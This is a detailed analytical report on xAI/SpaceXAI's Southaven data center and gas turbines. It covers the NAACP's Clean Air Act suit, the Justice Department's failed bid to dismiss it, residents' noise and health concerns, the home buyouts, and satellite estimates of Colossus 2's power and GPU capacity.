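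However, the EPA had not ordered xAI to do anything, and its January 2026 statement on portable turbines supported the NAACP's reading of the rules. The department reported Mississippi's view that the turbines needed no permit, but based its own case on the government's right to decide against enforcement, whether or not there was a violation.

The government can also block a citizen suit under the Act by bringing its own case and pursuing it diligently. The department argued that it should not have to prosecute a company just to stop someone else from doing so. That is a fair objection to the law's design, but it does not show that Congress created a second way to block one. Congress did give the government an explicit power to dismiss suits under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue over fraud against the government. The department cited that power to explain why such fraud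 suits are constitutional, but the comparison also shows that Congress knows how to write a dismissal power into a law.

The department's constitutional argument was narrower than xAI's. The department accepted that Congress can let injured people sue for their own compensation under laws such as the Civil Rights Act. It objected to a private group seeking fines for the Treasury when the government does not want them. It argued that this raises serious doubts under Article II, and that the court should therefore prefer any reasonable reading of the Clean Air Act that avoids those doubts, including one that lets the government dismiss the case.

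The department's argument conflicted with *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), in which the Supreme Court held that penalties paid to the Treasury can help private plaintiffs by deterring further violations. The department accepted that the decision bound the district court but reserved the right to argue on appeal that it was wrong. The NAACP was also asking for an order to stop the pollution, which would benefit its members directly. The department replied that this made no difference, because a right to dismiss would cover the whole case.

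On July 8, Kanu and Wittenberg (2026) reported in *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* that the department had added the backing of EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin to correct an apparent mistake in the motion. The Act gives the right to intervene to the EPA's administrator, which is probably why the department needed Zeldin.

The outcome matters well beyond Southaven, because the Clean Water Act, the Endangered Species Act and other major environmental laws have similar provisions. If the department were right, an administration could end any such suit against a company it wanted to protect, without giving reasons a court could review.

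### The Pentagon and Grok

The Justice Department attached a declaration by Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and artificial intelligence officer of the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense). Stanley called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". He wrote that Grok is one of four proprietary models that can support national security work and one of three suitable for critical operations on the military's secret and top-secret networks.

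As an example, Stanley said that during Operation Epic Fury, part of the war with Iran, a government version of Grok had helped American forces fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours. It did so through a military system called Maven. In *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*, DiGangi (2026) presented this as a revelation about Grok's part in the war.

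The declaration is good evidence that the military uses Grok for important work, but weaker evidence that it needs the Southaven turbines. The passages in the department's motion do not place the military's version of Grok at Colossus 2. According to those passages, a shortage of energy or computing capacity would make it harder to deploy, refine and upgrade the model. That concern is mostly about future versions, and it has some basis because SpaceX was training Grok-5 at Colossus 2.

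But SpaceX was also renting nearly half of the GPUs at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 to Anthropic, and more were due to go to Google from October. If the turbines stopped, SpaceX might be able to keep Grok running by taking capacity back from these customers. That could take months under the contracts and would lose the company rent, but it might prevent the loss of a military capability.

Governor Reeves supported the department in a letter dated May 29, warning that shutting down the turbines would cause an "immediate and substantial disruption to the State's economy". He also argued that the suit would upset the balance between state and federal regulators.

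The department argued that a court has no role in reviewing the government's reasons for dropping a case, so its national security argument explained the decision but was not open to rebuttal by the NAACP.

### October 19: the government may join but not dismiss

On October 19, Brown ruled that the Justice Department could intervene, since the Act gives it that right, but that it could not dismiss the NAACP's case.

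Brown rejected both parts of the department's argument. Courts choose a reading that avoids constitutional doubts only if the law's wording reasonably allows it. According to Earthjustice, Brown found no "fairly possible" reading of the Act that would let the government dismiss a citizen suit on its own. She also saw no need for such a reading, writing that she did not share the department's "serious constitutional doubts".

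Brown wrote that the government's role as primary enforcer does not give it "complete control over all Clean Air Act litigation". In her view, Congress wanted citizens to have access to the courts even if regulators hold back "for whatever reason", as Lin quotes the opinion. This is the more natural reading of the law, because a citizen suit is useful mainly when regulators have chosen not to act. The ruling did not decide whether the companies are liable, as The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) notes.

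The department had already asked the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, to pause the case. The appeals court refused shortly before Brown's decision because she had not yet ruled, so its refusal does not indicate how it would decide the main question. In its own effort to pause the case, xAI told the Fifth Circuit that the military relies on Grok for targeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

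On October 23, four days after losing, the department filed a claim against the NAACP. It asked the court to declare that the government can end the suit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). Brown had just answered largely the same question. A party usually can't appeal the refusal of a motion to dismiss until the case is over, so the department may have filed the claim partly to get a decision it can appeal sooner.

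### October 30: the turbines are not mobile sources

Brown rejected the company's motion on October 30. According to Bot Mutiny, which quotes the opinion, she found that the NAACP had the right to sue under the Act, that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's plan, and that the citizen-suit provision is constitutional.

The finding about mobile sources matters most for Southaven because MDEQ's exemption depended on that classification. Brown interpreted the term using the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts, under which the plant is not a mobile source (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She accepted that MDEQ had "fairly notified" the company of its view in 2025, but the court did not have to follow that view, so MDEQ's letter could not defeat the claims.

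On the constitutional question, Brown reasoned that citizen-suit plaintiffs are "not exercising the federal government's executive power" because they sue in their own name and seek penalties that "redress harm to themselves". This reasoning applies *Laidlaw* closely. If penalties protect the plaintiffs by discouraging future pollution, a suit for penalties is not purely a public prosecution.

Brown decided only that the NAACP's claims can proceed, not that the companies violated the Act. The Daily Memphian went a little further, reporting that the judge found a likely violation. But the ruling does resolve much of the first claim, because whether a trailer-mounted turbine is mobile under the plan is mainly a legal question and everyone agrees that there was no permit. To defeat that claim, SpaceXAI would need to find another exemption, change the judge's mind with new evidence or win on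 appeal.

The other two claims require more proof, because the NAACP has to show that the plant's potential emissions exceed the thresholds. That should be easy for nitrogen oxides but may be harder for formaldehyde. The estimate of 19 tons of formaldehyde for the first 27 turbines is less than twice the threshold, and it depends on how well the equipment burns its fuel. The plant was much larger by July 2026, so its potential emissions exceed the threshold by a wider margin.

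Brown has also not set a penalty. MDEQ's letter may still help the company on the penalty, because the Act requires courts to consider a violator's good-faith efforts to comply. The letter would help less with turbines that stayed longer than the 12 months it allowed.

MDEQ responded that the ruling does not bind it. This is correct in that MDEQ is not a defendant and the court has not ordered it to do anything, so it can keep treating the turbines as exempt under its own reading of state rules. But SpaceXAI and MZX Tech are defendants, and MDEQ's permission does not protect them if the federal court finds that they needed a permit.

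### The case in December

In late November, the October 30 ruling was still the latest development on the plaintiffs' case page, Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. A defendant normally has 14 days to answer the complaint after losing a motion to dismiss, and the two sides then exchange evidence. An answer from SpaceXAI would rule out the procedure that the Justice Department tried to use in June, because a plaintiff can drop a case without permission only before the defendant answers.

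The NAACP has not obtained an order to stop the turbines. When Lin described the case on October 21, the NAACP was still asking Brown to prohibit the company from running them without permits. Brown's October 30 ruling makes such an order more likely, because a judge deciding on a preliminary injunction considers whether the plaintiff is likely to win. The judge must also consider the harm to each side and the public interest, and Stanley's declaration could matter a lot to both. Brown denied the government a veto, but the government is a party to the case and can still argue that a shutdown would harm national defense.

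Instead of a complete shutdown, the court could order the company to stop only the turbines without catalytic controls, or give it time to move computing work elsewhere. Either would reduce the pollution with less risk to Grok, but the NAACP would get less than it asked for.

An appeal is the largest threat to the NAACP's case. In a 2024 Clean Air Act suit against ExxonMobil, eight Fifth Circuit judges signed an opinion raising concerns about citizen suits taking over the president's enforcement role. Seven signed an opinion rejecting those concerns, partly because the federal government supported that suit. The government opposes the NAACP's suit, so the appeals court could treat the two cases differently even if it accepted the seven judges' reasoning. *Laidlaw* still binds the Fifth Circuit, but the Supreme Court could reconsider it.

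The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* says a win for the plaintiffs would confirm to companies that a regulator's inaction, even combined with a state agency's approval, does not necessarily prevent a private suit. Brown's rulings support that conclusion, but a district court's decision does not bind other courts.

The removal schedule may matter as much as any appeal. If SpaceXAI removes the last temporary turbine by July 2027, an injunction against running them would have little effect, and the company could argue that the case is moot. The Fifth Circuit accepted a similar argument in a 2008 case against the city of Dallas, after the EPA had brought the city into compliance. The NAACP could answer that penalties for past violations would still deter the company from repeating them, and that the company has already used unpermitted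 turbines at two sites.

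## 2026: noise, air quality and health around the power plant

There is fairly strong evidence that noise from the Southaven power plant disturbs its neighbors. Residents describe the sound in similar terms, one of them has measured it, and the mayor, who supports the project, agrees that it is a problem. The evidence about air pollution is weaker. The main health study models the permanent turbines, which were not yet running, and the temporary ones ran for almost a year before the company agreed to monitor their emissions.

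### What residents hear

Jason Haley, whose house is among the closest to the plant, noticed a hum in August 2025, the month the first turbines arrived. He thought a neighbor had left a leaf blower running, but the sound was still there when he returned from a trip a week later. According to Mississippi Free Press, Haley hears a constant high-pitched hum and a lower churning like a hovering airplane, both indoors and outdoors. In January 2026 he told Southaven's aldermen that turbines running 16 to 24 hours a day had made life at home "torture".

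Gaffney reported that Taylor Logsdon's children, who live in the Colonial Hills subdivision, say the noise keeps them up at night. Krystal Polk canceled a Fourth of July gathering at the family house she owns across the road from the plant because of the noise and her worries about the air.

Devan Jenkins, who lives along the state line less than two miles from the plant, told the Memphis Flyer (2026) that the droning noise often gets louder at night and makes it hard to think or sleep. Jenkins blames the turbines, but the Tulane Road data center is a few hundred yards from her bedroom, so some of the noise may come from its cooling equipment.

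Officials told Haley and other neighbors that neither the police nor code enforcement had the authority to do anything about the noise.

### Noise measurements

Haley's decibel meter has shown levels from the 40s to the mid-50s. That is far too quiet to damage hearing, but the World Health Organization's 1999 guidelines recommend no more than 45 decibels outside bedrooms at night. The readings come from one resident's meter and include none from before the turbines arrived, so they don't show how much noise the plant added.

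Gaffney describes a March 2026 acoustic report that put the noise at 4 to 16 times the background level. The plant raised the level by about 6 to 12 decibels if the ratio refers to sound energy, or by about 20 to 40 decibels if it refers to perceived loudness. The lower range fits Haley's readings better. Mayor Darren Musselwhite also checked the neighborhood with a digital meter and acknowledged that the levels were often "unacceptable".

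Ordinary decibel readings may understate this kind of noise. Most meters use "A-weighting", which discounts low-pitched sound because the human ear is less sensitive to it. At 63 hertz, a deep hum, it subtracts about 26 decibels. A strong low-frequency sound can therefore produce a modest reading, even though it passes through closed windows and some people feel it as vibration. Haley told WPLN News (2026) that the noise is "a feeling" and described pressure and ringing in his ears, though he did not know whether he had developed tinnitus.

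Research on other kinds of noise makes it plausible that the turbines' noise harms health. Mathias Basner, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, has exposed sleeping volunteers to noise in a laboratory. They woke briefly, with higher blood pressure and heart rates, and did not remember waking when morning came. WPLN News also cites a European Union estimate that transport noise causes more than 60,000 premature deaths there each year. But most of this research concerns roads, railways and airports, whose noise comes and goes. The turbines' noise is nearly constant, so the estimates can't be used to calculate the number of illnesses in Southaven.

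### The $7 million sound wall

xAI finished a $7 million sound wall along the east side of the site in late November 2025. Musselwhite said it lowered the noise, and Haley disagreed. Logsdon told NBC News that neighbors call it "the Temu sound wall", after the discount retailer. In February, the north side of the site, facing the Polks' house, still had no wall.

Neither Musselwhite nor Haley gave noise readings from before and after the wall went up. Both could be partly right, because a barrier blocks high-pitched sound better than low-pitched sound, which bends over the top. The wall may have reduced the higher-pitched noise but done little about the low drone.

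The plant's growth could also have canceled any improvement from the wall. There were 18 turbines on the site when xAI finished the wall and 69 by July 2026. If all of them were equally loud and equally far away, the increase would add about 6 decibels, enough to offset a 6-decibel reduction from the wall. In August, Haley said that someone had told him the previous November to expect improvement within a week, and that the noise had not gotten any better.

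The company also pledged a $12.8 million berm, an earth embankment planted with evergreens. In January, Musselwhite said it would take two months to finish. When NBC News checked later that winter, work had not started, and engineers were still deciding which kind of barrier would work best. Musselwhite also said xAI was considering removing some of the louder turbines, but the total number of turbines had more than doubled by July.

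Musselwhite expects the permanent turbines to be quieter. Haley doubted this in January because the company planned 41, more than twice as many as were then running. By July, however, the plant had more than 41 turbines, so 41 would have been a reduction. The air permit does not guarantee less noise, because the Permit Board's review did not cover noise.

### How turbine exhaust forms ozone and fine particles

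Turbines emit very little ozone directly. It forms in the air from their nitrogen oxides:

1. Sunlight splits nitrogen dioxide into nitric oxide and a single oxygen atom.
2. The oxygen atom joins an ordinary oxygen molecule to make ozone.
3. Nitric oxide normally destroys ozone as it turns back into nitrogen dioxide. Volatile organic compounds, which come from vehicles, trees and the turbines themselves, help convert it without using up ozone, so ozone accumulates.

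This takes time and sunlight. Fresh exhaust can even lower ozone close to a plant and raise it miles downwind on a hot afternoon.

Fine particles, or PM2.5, are less than 2.5 micrometers across, small enough to travel deep into the lungs. Turbines emit some directly. More form downwind, when nitrogen oxides turn into nitric acid, which reacts with ammonia, much of it from farms, to make solid ammonium nitrate. People several miles away can therefore breathe pollution from the plant without seeing or hearing the plant itself.

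The American Lung Association gave both DeSoto County and Shelby County an F for high-ozone days from 2022 to 2024, according to Gaffney. The first turbine reached Southaven after that period, so the grades reflect an ozone problem that existed before the plant added any pollution.

### The EmPower study

The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which opposed the permanent plant, commissioned a health study from EmPower Analytics Group, a consulting company. Michael Cork, a Harvard-trained environmental health scientist who co-founded the company, led the study. The report is dated February 13, 2026, and SELC released it on February 16, the day before the public hearing on the permit.

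EmPower modeled the 41 permanent turbines, not the 27 temporary ones then on the site. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026) gives these results:

- Fine particles would increase by up to 0.5 micrograms per cubic meter in some communities. The largest increases would be in Whitehaven and Westwood in Tennessee, and Southaven and Horn Lake in Mississippi.
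- The health damage would cost $30 million to $44 million a year. This includes premature deaths, asthma, nonfatal heart attacks, hospital visits and missed school days.
- At 0.5 micrograms, the added risk of death per person would be similar to an average American's annual risk of dying because of drunk driving.

An increase of 0.5 micrograms is about 6% of the 9-microgram annual limit the EPA set in 2024. SELC's announcement does not name the computer model or give a number of deaths or illnesses, but deaths can be roughly estimated from the cost. Federal agencies value preventing one death at around $13 million. If deaths account for nearly all the cost, as they usually do in such studies, the total implies two or three deaths a year across the region.

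The drunk-driving comparison gives a similar result. About 12,400 Americans died in alcohol-related crashes in 2023, or nearly 4 per 100,000 people. In a city of Southaven's size, about 55,000 people, that rate would mean two deaths a year if everyone had the maximum exposure.

SELC says the proposed permit would allow the 41 turbines to emit nearly 20 tons of fine particles a year. That figure is hard to explain, because the NAACP, which SELC also represents, estimated about 180 tons from the first 27 temporary turbines, which had less than half the capacity. The permanent plant's catalysts are for gases, so they can't account for such a large difference. The 20 tons may be a mistake in the announcement. But if EmPower used that number and the NAACP's is more accurate, the study underestimates the harm.

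SELC has an interest in the result, which is a reason to check the study's assumptions but not to dismiss the study. On February 25, Cohen, a member of Congress from Memphis, asked xAI's Brent Mayo what the company was doing to reduce its effects on air quality and health (Cohen, 2026). xAI did not respond to the Memphis Flyer's requests for comment on its plans for the plant.

### What people have actually breathed

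The EmPower study can't show what residents have breathed, because the turbines it modeled were not running. The temporary turbines were a very different source of pollution:

| | Permanent plant | Temporary turbines, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turbines | 41 | 69 |
| Generating capacity | about 1,200 MW | about 1,775 MW |
| Potential nitrogen oxides per year | about 423 tons | more than 5,000 tons |
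| Potential fine particles per year | nearly 20 tons, according to SELC | more than 400 tons |

The last column gives the NAACP's estimates of what the turbines could emit. Actual emissions were lower, because the number of turbines grew gradually and they did not all run at once. Thermal drone footage from early 2026 showed 15 running, according to Newser's *Miss. Town Fights xAI Plant*, when there were 27 on the site. Thermal footage doesn't show what is in a turbine's exhaust or where the wind takes it.

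Even a model of the right turbines could misestimate people's exposure if it relied on permitted or potential emissions. A person's exposure depends on which turbines ran, how well their pollution controls worked, the weather and how long the person was outdoors. To measure it, researchers would need operating records, exhaust tests and air monitors upwind and downwind of the plant.

Some of that information should now become available, because SpaceXAI agreed in July 2026 to monitor emissions (Hardiman, 2026, *SpaceXAI agrees to emissions monitoring for MS power plant*). This monitoring can't measure the first year's emissions, though, and measurements at the plant do not directly show what reached people's homes.

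Logsdon's home PM2.5 monitors can record a rise in particles but can't show whether it came from turbine exhaust, traffic or smoke. They also don't measure nitrogen oxides or formaldehyde. An expert POCIT (2026) interviewed about xAI's data centers said it was difficult to make broad statements about any one facility's health effects without reliable monitoring data.

Residents' accounts of symptoms have the same limitation. Chestela Farmer, a mother who lives in the neighborhood next to the plant, said at the February hearing that breathing had become harder in her home. Her account is a good reason to investigate, but high ozone, allergies or an infection could cause similar symptoms. Comparing local asthma visits before and after August 2025 would provide better evidence.

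### Reassurances and the Memphis studies

MDEQ's Jaricus Whitlock told the same hearing that the permanent plant "can comply" with air quality standards if it follows its permit. His conclusion is about future operation and does not cover the temporary turbines.

At the Permit Board's meeting in March, a speaker gave a stronger assurance, saying that "not a single person around our facilities" would be exposed to unhealthy air. Particle News attributes the claim to an MDEQ official, but the speaker was almost certainly Mayo, who was speaking for the company. The longer quotation in Briefly's *Elon Musk's AI Power Plant Approved in Mississippi, Sparking Community Backlash* includes the words "above and beyond what is required by law", which Mayo used at that meeting.

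Musselwhite called the environmental risk "very low", according to Our Tupelo. In a post quoted by 512 Pixels, he praised the emission controls on the company's SMT-130 turbines. But most of the plant's early capacity came from the larger TM2500s, which have weaker controls.

Studies of Colossus 1 in Memphis are somewhat more reassuring. AM 920 The Answer's *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens* describes research that used a computer model, satellite data on fine particles and ground monitors. The researchers calculated that the turbines contributed very little to local pollution. Chunrong Jia, a University of Memphis professor, reached a similar conclusion, but only if xAI's own figures were accurate, according to the Daily Memphian's *Professor says xAI turbines don’t affect air quality*. However, Particle News mentions a University of Tennessee study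 that linked the turbines to more pollution in Greater Memphis.

None of these results transfers easily to Southaven. Jia noted that Colossus 1 stands in a large area of vacant land. Houses stand half a mile from the Southaven plant, which by July 2026 had about twice as many turbines as Colossus 1 at its peak.

### The neighbors' lawsuit

Haley, Logsdon and a third resident, Preston Herrington, sued xAI, SpaceX and MZX Tech in federal court on June 8, 2026, according to Mississippi Free Press (2026). They filed a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of a larger group with similar complaints. The group would consist of residents of Southaven and neighboring Horn Lake, according to *Class Action Lawsuit Against xAI, SpaceX, and MZX Tech* (2026) by Miner, Barnhill & Galland, one of the law firms representing the plaintiffs. The complaint alleges that the noise and vibration affect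 thousands of people.

The NAACP's case is about air permits, and any penalties would mostly go to the government. The neighbors want compensation for emotional distress and lost property value, and they want the companies to give up some of their profits, the Miami Herald reported. The air permit and MDEQ's exemption do not directly address these claims, because neither limits noise.

The readings and the mayor's remarks help the residents show that the noise exists, but proving how much value each house has lost may be harder. One 76-year-old neighbor said, "I couldn't give my house away with all this noise", but an appraisal or a comparison of sale prices would be stronger evidence. The company denies the claims, and the court had not ruled on them by late October.

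### The offer to buy homes

In September 2026, a letter showed that the company was prepared to buy houses near the plant from owners who agreed not to join the noise lawsuit, Ireland (2026) reported in *xAI Looks to Buy Out Southaven Residents Who Agree Not to Sue*. Some owners by the plant had heard about the plan from the news but had not received an offer, according to the Daily Memphian's *Southaven homeowners by SpaceXAI power plant haven’t received offer for their land*.

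By late October, real estate agents were going door to door in Colonial Hills. A letter from MZX Tech said the company "requires property for its business purposes". According to EconoTimes' *MZX Tech Home Offers Tie Southaven Buyouts to Noise-Claim Release* (2026), sellers must release their claims connected to the lawsuit. They would then lose the right to compensation for noise they had already lived with, as well as the chance to join the case later.

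The best figures come from an investigation by the Guardian, which Bot Mutiny's *xAI Offers to Buy Southaven Homes Near Turbine Plant* (2026) summarizes:

- A realtor said in a recorded conversation that the target was 418 homes.
- The realtor said that 18 owners had agreed to sell.
- County records showed that MZX Tech had bought five homes since October 9.
- The average house price in the area was about $180,000.

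The company did not respond to questions about the first two figures. The 18 agreements were about 4% of the target and the five completed purchases about 1%, so the plan was less far along than headlines such as Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceX buying out 418 homes near flagship AI data center* suggest.

At the average price, all 418 homes would cost about $75 million, less than two days of the rent Anthropic pays SpaceX. The company could easily afford that, and every sale would remove potential members from the lawsuit. The offer may still be worth taking for an owner who wants to leave and fears nobody else will buy. Gavin Foust, who lives near one of the plaintiffs, said that his elderly neighbors had agreed to sell but that he would refuse because of the condition.

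Musselwhite wrote on October 1 that the purchases would accompany noise reduction and housing for incoming employees. If employees move into the houses, the company will still have to make the plant quieter for them.

### Local opinion

The unanimous opposition at February's permit hearing may not reflect local opinion, because people who attend such hearings are not a representative sample. The Daily Memphian found that owners near the plant had mixed feelings about selling and about the noise. Some opponents have considered leaving. Shannon Samsa of the Safe and Sound Coalition told Floodlight that she and her husband were reconsidering whether to raise a family in Southaven.

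Supporters mainly point to public revenue. Musselwhite, who grew up in Colonial Hills, said the money would pay for more police officers, firefighters and emergency medical technicians, and for better roads and schools. An xAI affiliate gave Southaven's police $1.38 million. In August 2026 the company said it was investing $40 million in local emergency response, according to the Daily Memphian's *SpaceXAI says its working on training center for Southaven first responders* (2026). This may be the same $40 million that MZX Tech agreed to pay in its land exchange with the city, since one of the new data centers is on the old police and fire training ground.

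EmPower's estimate of $30 million to $44 million in annual health damage is between half and three quarters of the $60 million in annual revenue that Musselwhite projected for DeSoto County. Whitehaven and Westwood, in Memphis, would have some of the largest increases in particle pollution but receive none of that revenue, although Memphis collects its own taxes from the company. Justin J. Pearson, a Tennessee state representative whose district includes part of the affected area, called the plan environmental racism because the pollution would fall most heavily on largely Black neighborhoods that already have high rates of chronic illness.

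Some local officials support the project with reservations. Alderman George Payne told Gaffney that it is hard for any community to turn down so much money. Alderman William Jerome signed a nondisclosure agreement a few days before the project became public. He argued that the turbines were "unpermitted" but "not illegal", a view that the federal judge's October ruling has since undercut. Both said they would hold the company to its promise of a quieter permanent plant, and Jerome advised other cities to put data centers far from homes and check their zoning first.

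## February to December 2026: what was built and how much power it uses

MACROHARDRR almost certainly missed its planned February 2026 opening, unless starting up a small group of machines counts as opening. It probably began running between early April and mid-June. By late October, it was one of three working buildings at Colossus 2, and the computers at Colossus 2 could draw about 1.2 GW. SpaceXAI was also building two more data centers in Southaven by then.

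### When MACROHARDRR opened

The Mississippi governor's office gave February as the opening date, at most 67 days after xAI bought the warehouse on December 23. The first group of computers at Colossus 2 took 91 days, according to SpaceX's registration statement (cited in Winer, 2026, *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI*). At that pace, MACROHARDRR would have opened around March 24.

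Satellite images suggest that MACROHARDRR opened later still. Epoch AI numbers the buildings at Colossus 2 without naming them, but their identities can be inferred. Building 1 is the Tulane Road building, where the company started. Building 3 had only half a roof in June, so it must be Minihard, a new building next door at 5414 Tulane Road. That leaves MACROHARDRR, which was already a finished warehouse, as Building 2.

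On April 6, contractors were only starting to build the main cooling equipment for Building 2. Without it, the building could not have run tens of thousands of processors. A few racks with portable coolers might have been running since February, but that would meet only the wording of the January promise.

Epoch AI believes that Colossus 2 as a whole had about 440,000 processors by mid-June. Musk planned to put 330,000 in the Tulane Road building and 220,000 each in MACROHARDRR and Minihard, according to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026), a Russian account of a report by the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. Minihard was not ready, so MACROHARDRR probably had at least 110,000 of the 440,000. The number could be lower if the Tulane Road building can hold more than 330,000, or if SpaceX was late with the expansion it had described to investors.

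Strebig still listed MACROHARDRR as "under construction" on September 4. It could still have opened in June, because a data center can run its first halls while electricians finish the others. Winer reports that Epoch AI counted three buildings as operational on October 28. They are presumably the Tulane Road building, MACROHARDRR and Minihard.

### How satellite images reveal power capacity

The cooling equipment outside a data center limits how much power the computers inside can draw. Epoch AI uses this to estimate IT power:

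1. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit in a satellite image and count the units. In the sharpest images, where a pixel covers 30 centimeters or less, they can also count the fans on each unit.
2. A model converts those counts into the amount of heat the equipment can remove.
3. The analysts compare the result with other evidence, such as company filings, drone photographs and the number of turbines.

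In September 2025, Epoch AI counted 121 chillers in an image of the Tulane Road building and calculated that they could support 200 MW, or about 1.65 MW each. The company's own figures later implied 239 MW of IT power for the computers that started running there in October. Epoch AI's estimate was 16% lower, but more chillers may have arrived in the six weeks between the image and the computers starting.

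The method measures how much a site could run, but not whether its processors are installed or switched on. It can still help expose exaggeration. When Musk spoke of starting up 1 GW at Colossus 2 in January 2026, an analysis of satellite images found enough cooling for only 350 MW, according to ServerNews. Even that was probably more than the computers needed. Epoch AI's timeline now gives 239 MW for January, although it notes that xAI had been adding chillers, batteries and turbines since October.

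Epoch AI's published estimate for June is 946 MW, based on the processors and power that SpaceX described in its prospectus. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* lists enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough turbines for about 900 MW. The published estimate is 11% above the cooling figure and 5% above the turbine figure, which gives some idea of the margin of error.

Those are small differences for measurements from space, but the three figures are not fully independent, because Epoch AI knew what SpaceX had told investors. A margin of error of 10 to 20% seems reasonable for Colossus 2. Spare coolers would make the estimate too high, and portable coolers brought in after the image was taken would make it too low. The error could be much larger at a site whose owner had published nothing.

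### The measured capacity and the promised 2 GW

The figures for the project differ mostly because they measure different things at different times:

| Figure | What it measures | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 GW | "Training compute", a goal from January | All the company's data centers around Memphis |
| 946 MW | IT power in June, estimated | Tulane Road building and MACROHARDRR |
| 1.4 GW | "Compute capacity" at the end of June, from the company | All the company's data centers |
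| 1,775 MW | Generating capacity in July | The 69 temporary turbines |
| 1,246 MW | IT power on October 28, estimated | Three buildings at Colossus 2 |
| 1,680 MW | Total demand at full load on October 28, estimated | Three buildings at Colossus 2 |

When Heffernan cited the 946 MW figure in mid-September, it was still Epoch AI's latest, but it came from an image taken on June 15. It excludes Colossus 1 and Minihard. By late October, Colossus 2 had grown to 1,246 MW, which made it the largest AI data center in the world by Epoch AI's ranking, ahead of Amazon's New Carlisle campus at 1,037 MW. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) also calls it the world's largest. The paper places it in Tennessee, although one of its three working buildings is in Mississippi.

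Colossus 1 belongs in any comparison with the 2 GW, since Musk was describing the company's total. Its 340 MW of IT power brings the October figure to about 1.6 GW. The table compares that capacity with each possible meaning of Musk's figure:

| Meaning of "2 GW" | Capacity on October 28 | Share of the 2 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Server power | 1.4 GW | 70% |
| IT power | 1.6 GW | 79% |
| Total demand | 2.2 GW | 108% |

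Musk most likely meant server power. By that measure, the company had added roughly 0.9 GW in ten months to the about 0.5 GW it started with, reaching about 70% of the 2 GW goal. It was behind on its February opening, but it had not broken its promise to reach 2 GW, which had no deadline.

SpaceX's own figure for its compute capacity is close to Epoch AI's estimate. SiliconANGLE reports that the company's capacity reached 1.4 GW in the second quarter, up from 0.4 GW a year earlier. Epoch AI's June estimates for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 total 1.29 GW of IT power. Smaller sites, such as the company's Atlanta data center, could account for some of the difference.

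### Whether the turbines could keep up

In the summer, the temporary turbines could produce 1,775 MW, much more than Colossus 2 needed. Its 946 MW of IT power meant a total demand of 1.1 to 1.4 GW, based on Epoch AI's general range for cooling and other overhead. That left the company at least 350 MW to cover breakdowns, maintenance and new computers.

By October the new computers had used up most of that reserve. Total demand at full load had risen to about 1,680 MW, 95 MW less than the turbines' combined capacity. The average turbine has a capacity of about 26 MW, so four failures would have caused a shortage. The turbines may also produce less than their ratings. In 2025 the company's consultant expected the first 18 to deliver about 12% less in Southaven than the manufacturers' figures. The same reduction across all 69 would leave about 1,570 MW. The company was due to start removing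 the turbines in August.

Either the computers were not all running at full load or other sources were also supplying power. Batteries can cover short gaps, such as a failure or a maintenance stop, but the turbines or the grid must recharge them. A satellite image from July shows 720 Tesla Megapacks, according to Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center*. Heffernan gives the company's figure of 3.3 gigawatt-hours of storage, enough to run Colossus 2 at full load for about two hours. In November, *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) put the batteries "already being installed" at 5.9 gigawatt-hours, enough for about three and a half hours.

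The grid was supplying almost no power to Colossus 2. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) cites an August report that Memphis's utility, MLGW, was delivering less than 160 MW to the Tulane Road and Colossus 1 sites combined. Colossus 1 alone had been receiving 150 MW since 2025.

On August 20, TVA's board approved an agreement to supply two of the buildings at Colossus 2 with more than 100 MW of "firm" power, meaning that TVA commits to having it available. MZX Tech will buy the power directly from TVA at a new rate for large data centers, which Voltgrid News describes as a 10% increase. SpaceXAI will also build the transmission lines and transformers, so other customers won't pay for them.

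Musk announced a much larger connection on November 29, writing that a 500-kilovolt link to TVA's network would provide "almost a gigawatt of additional power". That voltage is normal for moving large amounts of power over long distances. He gave no date for the link, and neither TVA nor MLGW had confirmed it or the amount of power when Voltgrid News reported the announcement that day.

The computers' actual electricity use is uncertain without meter readings. The three buildings working in October would use 1.0 to 1.3 GW at the typical average of 60 to 80% of capacity.

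### The processors

In late September, SpaceXAI planned to add 660,000 GPUs by the end of the year, which would bring its total to nearly 1.44 million, according to Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*. This implies that it already had about 780,000. The number looks oddly precise until one adds up the plans for each building:

| Data center | GPUs installed or planned |
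|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 230,000 |
| Tulane Road building | 330,000 |
| MACROHARDRR | 220,000 |
| Minihard | 220,000 |
| Gun Range and Spam, together | about 420,000 |
| Total | about 1.42 million |

The first three rows add up to exactly 780,000, so by the company's count, the Tulane Road building and MACROHARDRR were probably full by late September, and the 660,000 new GPUs were for Minihard, Gun Range and Spam. This is an inference from matching totals, but it fits Epoch AI's timeline well.

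A full MACROHARDRR would have about 440 MW of server power and 500 MW of IT power, if each of its processors draws as much as those in the second group at Colossus 2. The building named in the January announcement would then account for about a quarter of the 2 GW. At Epoch AI's standard cost per megawatt, filling it would cost about $19 billion. The governor's figure of more than $20 billion is plausible for this one building and its chips, though SpaceX has not published what it spent there.

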